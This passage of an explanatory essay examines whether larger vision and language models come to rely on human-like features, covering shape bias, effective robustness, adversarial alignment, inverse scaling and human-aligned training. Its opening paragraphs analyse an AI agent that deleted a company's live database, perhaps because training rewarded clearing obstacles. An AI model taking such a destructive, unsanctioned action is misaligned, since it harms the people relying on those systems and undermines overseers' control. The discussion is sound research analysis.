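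Training may also have rewarded something else. If developers train an agent mostly on tasks that it passes by finishing the job, it may learn to remove whatever is in the way and give little weight to anything the test doesn't check. Such an agent could delete the database even if it had an excellent model of the company's systems. That would be a failure of its aims more than of its world model. Training could also produce either of the other two failures, for example by never rewarding the agent for checking which system it was about to change.

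All three explanations predict the same deletion, and the public accounts contain little evidence to distinguish them. Experimenters could learn more by rebuilding the situation with harmless data and running it many times. Before each deletion, they could ask the agent what the command would destroy. If it usually answered "a test copy", that would favor the first explanation. If it correctly named the live database and deleted it anyway, they could rule out simple ignorance, but they would still need to change the training rewards to test whether those were responsible. Asking the question might make the agent more careful, so they would also need runs without it.

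## Whether larger models close the gap

One deleted database is little evidence of whether a larger model would have made the same mistake. To test claim 4 from the opening list, that more scale will not fix the problem, researchers have to vary a model's size, its training data or the computation it uses, and measure what changes. Few experiments vary only one of these. Companies usually train larger models on more data, and they generally don't publish the sizes of their best models. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from vision models built between 2021 and 2023, and from language models of about the same period.

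### Shape preference at 22 billion weights

ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, more than five times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained it on about four billion labelled images and then adapted it to ImageNet. On pictures like the cat with elephant skin, when its answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 87% of the time. The figure is 96% for people and between 20% and 30% for most other vision models.

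This large rise can't be credited to size alone, because many of the comparison models had also learned from far fewer images. Design affects the score too. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) describes a CNN whose layers combine information across windows of up to 31 × 31 positions instead of the usual 3 × 3. The network classified images by shape much more often than ordinary CNNs did. A version of the network with 3 × 3 windows scored about the same as a standard ResNet.

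A higher shape preference also doesn't guarantee more human-like mistakes. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that a vision transformer followed shape more often than a ResNet, but the ResNet's errors overall looked more like people's. Both can be true because the shape score leaves out every answer that matched neither the image's shape nor its texture.

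ViT-22B set a record for making mistakes on the same pictures as people. Djolonga and colleagues tested three versions of it that differed in image resolution. One version made the most human-like errors, another had the 87% shape preference, and the third was the most robust to changed conditions. So even among versions of one network at one size, which is most like people depends on the measure.

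### Accuracy on the line

A better model usually scores higher on every test, whether or not the conditions are familiar. To find out whether it depends less on familiar conditions, researchers compare its accuracy under changed conditions with the accuracy they would predict from its score on the ordinary test.

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues made this comparison for a large number of image classifiers and several changes of conditions. They called the pattern they found "accuracy on the line". Once they had rescaled the accuracies to spread out the values near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a straight line for many of the changes. With log-odds as the scale, the line has the form

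logit(accuracy after the change) ≈ *a* × logit(ordinary accuracy) + *b*,

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A model's height above this line is its *effective robustness*. A larger model that only moves along the line makes fewer mistakes everywhere, but its advantage under new conditions is no greater than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

Google's vision transformers allow a fairly clean test of the effect of model size. The researchers froze each network, trained only a final layer on ImageNet, and then tested it on ObjectNet, a set of photos of oddly placed household objects.

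| Model | Weights | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G | 1.8 billion | 89.0% | 69.6% |
| ViT-e | 3.9 billion | 89.3% | 71.5% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.5% | 74.3% |

ViT-e and ViT-22B were trained on the same images, so ViT-22B's 2.8-point gain on ObjectNet comes from its larger size and the extra computation. ImageNet accuracy rose by only a quarter of a point. This suggests that size helps more with unusual photographs than with ordinary ones, although some wrong labels in ImageNet keep even a very good model from scoring much higher there. The ObjectNet gain is modest for a network more than five times larger.

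Further training on ImageNet had the opposite effect. Adjusting all of ViT-e's weights on ImageNet, at a higher resolution, raised its accuracy there by 1.6 points but its accuracy on ObjectNet by only 0.5. Djolonga and colleagues saw the same fall in effective robustness across their models. Training on a narrower collection of images evidently made the networks more specialised.

CLIP is the best-known model that lies well above the line. It differed from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in several ways, and in 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the number of training pictures, the mix of pictures, captions in training, captions at test time, and the training objective.

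To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that photographers had written for nearly half a million ImageNet pictures. A CLIP-style network trained on these captions was no more robust than standard ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the more varied mix of pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. This fits the earlier finding that training on sixteen times as many pictures of the same kind hardly changed how much a network depended on backgrounds.

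Variety is harder to obtain than this suggests. Thao Nguyen and colleagues compared six collections of captioned pictures, also in 2022. Each collection helped with some changes of conditions more than others, and none was best for all of them. Mixing collections often produced less robustness than using the best one alone. A broader collection therefore has to include the right kinds of variation in a large enough proportion, as in the camel calculation.

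### Polar bears on grass

ObjectNet's designers chose positions and settings that are unusual in ImageNet, so ObjectNet may miss associations that CLIP learned from other data. To look for these, Qizhou Wang and colleagues sorted photographs of animals by background in 2024 and, for each animal, picked one background on which a CLIP model did well and another on which it did badly. The model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only about 71% of those on grass.

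Other CLIP models, with different designs and training data, also lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet classifiers were affected much less. This shows that CLIP has not learned to ignore backgrounds. But it is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of model, because the experimenters used a CLIP model's failures to choose the backgrounds. Using an ImageNet classifier's failures would probably have favoured CLIP.

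Wang and colleagues also found that larger CLIP models, and those trained on higher-quality data, lost less accuracy. Greater size therefore seems to help even with a bias learned from broad training data.

Larger models still reproduce the correlations in their data, though, because doing so is part of being accurate. Djolonga and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their networks' features to predict, for example, whether a person in a photograph was smiling. The answer was correlated with gender in the data. Larger networks made the classifier more accurate and narrowed the difference in accuracy between men and women, but they did not by themselves change how unequally it gave the answer "smiling" to the two groups.

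### Better classifiers, stranger weak points

Results on deliberately altered pictures are less encouraging. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, compared 283 image classifiers. They did not vary size directly. They ordered the networks by ImageNet accuracy, which reflects size, data, design and training method together. For each network and each of 1,000 photographs, they took three steps:

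1. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that made the network change its answer.
2. They measured the size of that change.
3. They compared the places where the change fell with a map of the parts that people had marked as useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

More accurate networks needed larger changes before they went wrong. The rank correlation between accuracy and the size of the change was 0.70, where 1 would mean the two always rose together. But the changes matched the human maps less well in more accurate networks, with a rank correlation of −0.53. The average match was 0.38 for one network with 79% accuracy on ImageNet and −0.15 for the most accurate network, at 90%, so the changes for that network fell slightly more on parts people considered unimportant.

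This is some of the best evidence against the idea that networks come to rely on what people rely on as they improve. But part of the result may come from the networks' design. Vision transformers tolerated larger changes than CNNs and matched the human maps less well. If transformers are more common among the more accurate networks, that would produce both trends even if scale had no effect of its own. The search in step 1 also used only three rounds of adjustment at each strength, so it may have overestimated the smallest change for networks that are hard to search.

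There is a theoretical reason to expect that size should help against such changes. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that if a network with *p* weights closely fits *n* noisy examples of *d* numbers each, its output must be able to change at a rate of at least roughly

√(*nd*/*p*)

as the input changes, under certain assumptions about the data. A network that reacts smoothly therefore needs on the order of *nd* weights, far more than it needs just to fit the examples. But the theorem gives only a minimum. A network with enough weights can still react sharply to tiny changes, and nothing in the theorem makes a smooth network pay attention to faces.

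Overall similarity to people also gives models little protection against adversarial attacks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, tested 144 vision models with a stronger set of attacks. A model's average similarity to human behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in robustness to the weakest attacks, and almost none for larger ones. Particular similarities mattered more. Robust models processed texture in a more human-like way, while models that could recognise objects with their overall structure broken up tended to be less robust. The study didn't vary model size, but its results are a reason not to assume that a rise in one human-likeness score means a rise in all of them.

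### Tasks on which larger language models do worse

In 2022, Ian McKenzie and colleagues offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models perform worse, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. They described 11 such tasks. In one, the model is told to complete a famous saying with a word other than the usual one. Larger models had memorized the saying better and were more likely to give the familiar ending despite the instruction.

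Another task tests relevance directly. The model reads a short description of a situation and a question about it, then picks which of two pieces of information would help answer the question. One option repeats information already in the description, and larger models picked that option more often. McKenzie and colleagues attribute several of the results to models doing an easier task contained in the real one. Here, the easier task is to find the sentence that best matches the description.

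Jason Wei and colleagues then tried the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, accuracy fell and then rose as models grew, and on one it rose throughout. The main PaLM models were trained on the same text, so the differences between them come from size and computation.

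A made-up example shows how this U shape can arise. Suppose a test has two-option questions that contain the word "not", such as which of two animals is not a mammal. A small model can't tell which animal is the mammal, so it guesses and scores 50%. A medium model can tell 80% of the time but overlooks the "not", so it picks the wrong animal 80% of the time and scores 20%. A large model is no better than the medium one at telling which animal is the mammal, but it takes the "not" into account and scores 80%. The medium model scores lowest even though it is better than the small one at identifying mammals and no worse at handling "not".

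For this reason, inverse scaling over a limited range is weak evidence for claim 4. It can mean that the model has learned the material but not yet which part of the question decides the answer. Still, the U-shaped results don't guarantee that performance will recover on every task, and the point at which models stopped doing the easier task instead of the intended one differed between tasks. A larger model's recovery also doesn't help someone who is using a medium-sized one.

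There seems to be no equally well-controlled study of the leading models of 2026. For example, the models that answered the paired car wash questions came from different companies and differed in data and training as well as size. The models behind the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during the year also differed in more than size.

### More time to think

Recent models can also use more computation after training, by writing out more reasoning before they answer. Aryo Gema and colleagues studied this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one example, they asked how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added a remark about the probability that the apple is a particular variety. The answer is two. As Claude models reasoned for longer on such questions, irrelevant details distracted them more. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted these details better, but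 when a simple question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply the puzzle's solution.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. When models reasoned briefly, they gave most weight to hours of study, the best predictor. When they reasoned longer, some shifted weight to plausible but less useful facts such as sleep or stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. These models evidently started with a sensible guess about what mattered and moved away from it as they reasoned longer, which fits claim 3 better than claim 1.

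The experimenters varied the length of reasoning either by asking for more of it or by sampling several answers to the same question and ranking them by length. The ranking is harder to interpret, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Asking for more reasoning avoids that problem but might lead the model to treat the question as harder than it looks, and so to give more weight to the odd remark about apple varieties.

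These tasks were also designed to expose the problem, and longer reasoning helps with many other tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness mostly rose with its reasoning effort. Extra reasoning seems most useful when the model still has to find the relevant facts. When a question already contains them along with a distractor, extra reasoning gives the model more chances to use the distractor.

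### Teaching networks what people notice

Psychologists often measure how people organise objects in their minds by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can get an answer from a vision network by finding the two pictures that produce the most similar activations and treating the third as the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time. Even a perfect model of the average person would match them only about 67% of the time, because people disagree with each other.

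Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on many networks of different sizes and designs. A network's size and design had little effect on how well it agreed with people, while its training data and objective had much more. Larger models may classify more pictures correctly without getting closer to people's judgments of similarity.

However, the networks contained more of the human pattern than these scores suggest. Muttenthaler and colleagues used human answers to learn a single linear transformation that stretched some directions in a network's activations and shrank others, and agreement with people rose substantially. As with the retrained last layer on Waterbirds, much of the information was already in the network and only needed different weights.

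*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a 2025 paper by Muttenthaler and another group of colleagues, extended the method. They adjusted one network to fit a fairly small set of human answers, then used it to generate a much larger set of human-like answers for new pictures. Other networks trained on this larger set agreed better with people, both on fine distinctions and on broad ones such as living versus non-living. These networks also learned new categories better from a few examples and did better on some out-of-distribution tests. The gains came from a different kind of training signal, with no increase in network size.

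The *neural harmonizer*, which Linsley and colleagues also tested, teaches a network where to look instead of which objects are alike. For each training picture, it calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer and compares the result with the parts that people marked as useful. The network then learns to reduce

classification error + *λ* × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *N*<sub>*i*</sub> − *H*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖,

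plus a standard penalty on large weights. *N*<sub>*i*</sub> is the network's map and *H*<sub>*i*</sub> the human map, both rescaled and blurred to level *i*, and *λ* sets how much the match with people counts. Comparing the maps at several levels of blur means that a network is not penalised heavily for focusing on a spot just beside the one that people marked.

People had marked the parts they found relevant in nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures, and "harmonized" networks were trained on these markings. The smallest attacks that fooled them fell on human-relevant parts more than the attacks on any other network in the study. In a picture of a monkey, for instance, the attack distorted the face and left the background alone. A harmonized ResNet-50 also tolerated fairly large changes. The smallest successful attacks on it had an average size of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for a network trained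 specifically to resist attacks, and the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet.

The match improved partly because the experimenters used the same kind of human map to train the networks and to score them. The greater tolerance is more informative, because the training didn't directly reward it. But a map of important places only partly captures what is relevant, since a network could focus on the monkey's face and still respond to the texture of its fur.

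### Scoring Shah's forecast

Shah expected powerful systems to move towards human features because they would train on a much wider range of cases. The part of his forecast about breadth has held up well. CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images, and the taxi network trained on random walks learned a far better map than networks trained on efficient routes. The polar bear example shows that a broad dataset still has misleading patterns of its own, but Shah never claimed that breadth would remove them all.

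His claim about generalization was also more modest than the results might suggest. In an interview with AI Impacts, he said that generalization outside the training distribution is very hard to get, and that his account mostly didn't require it because training would cover a wide variety of tasks. On that view, a system can look as if it knows what matters simply because few situations are new to it.

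His prediction about which features would appear is partly confirmed. In 2019 he doubted that image classifiers had a concept of three-dimensional space. Djolonga and colleagues later took networks trained only to label pictures, froze them, and trained a linear readout to estimate distances in driving scenes from their features. The readout came within about 10% of the true distance for 33% of points with ViT-e and 41% with the larger ViT-22B. Both networks were trained on the same images, so the larger size made the information easier to read. But the height of a point in a view from a car already indicates roughly how far away it is, so this is weaker evidence of a concept of space than it sounds.

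Deception was another of Shah's examples. In 2024, the Anthropic researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also reported features related to deception. This fits his guess about what such systems would represent, but it doesn't show how much these features affect ordinary answers. Shah thought that people probably learn about causes by acting on the world and seeing the response. Labeled pictures don't provide that experience, so the vision results can't test that part of his forecast.

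Shah was less successful in predicting interpretability. He expected individual units in a network to become easier to understand, and joked that classifiers at the time had units for odd concepts like "lemon tennis balls". In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with nine vision models that varied in size and training data. They showed people pictures that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. People did no better with units from larger models, or models trained on more data, than with those from GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. Researchers do understand more of what large language models represent than they did in 2019, but they needed new methods such as sparse autoencoders.

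The evidence is mixed on the claim that systems would *use* broadly human features. Shape preference rose with scale, similarity judgements hardly changed with size, and the weak points of better classifiers became less human. Shah allowed that systems would eventually go beyond human features. A network that classifies better than its predecessors with less human-like features might be an early case of this, or it might have learned more shortcuts that happen to work on ImageNet. Measuring accuracy and similarity to people can't distinguish the two.

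### Telling breadth from a sense of relevance

Suppose a large new model recognises cows on beaches and a small old one does not. The new model may be better at working out which features matter, and it may also have seen thousands of cows on beaches. In the camel calculation, about 6% of photographs from the second region were enough to make shape the better cue. Billions of pictures from the internet will pass a similar threshold for many unusual combinations.

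CLIP-style models do well on drawings and paintings of objects, and much of this ability comes from having seen such images in training. Researchers had taken it as a sign of robustness because ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, but CLIP models learn from internet images, which include many drawings. In 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted a large collection of captioned pictures into photographs and artistic renditions, and trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. These models did much worse on renditions than models whose training data included some.

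A full test would vary both the size of the network and the breadth of its training data. Experimenters would train a small and a large network on a narrow collection of pictures, and another small and large network on a broad collection with the same number of pictures. If the small network trained on broad data handled new backgrounds and the large one trained on narrow data did not, breadth would be the cause. If the large network beat the small one on new backgrounds with both collections, and by more than its ordinary accuracy predicts, size would have its own effect.

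That still wouldn't separate a general sense of relevance from familiarity with particular changes. To do so, the experimenters would have to leave at least one kind of change out of every training collection. The broad collection might vary the backgrounds but show every animal from the side and in its natural colours, while the test used animals seen from above or painted blue. If a network trained on the broad collection had only learned not to rely on backgrounds, it should do no better on blue cows than one trained on the narrow collection, but it should do better if it had learned something more general about what makes an animal a cow. People should take the same test, because some changes would confuse them as well.

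Language models are harder to test this way because nobody can easily search trillions of words for every form of a distractor. EleutherAI, a research group, has released the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. All were trained on the same text in the same order, so experimenters can vary size while holding the data fixed. But even the largest is small by current standards and poor at word problems. For the leading models, outsiders can at least write new kinds of distractors after training, pair each question with another in which the distracting sentence does matter, and keep both private.
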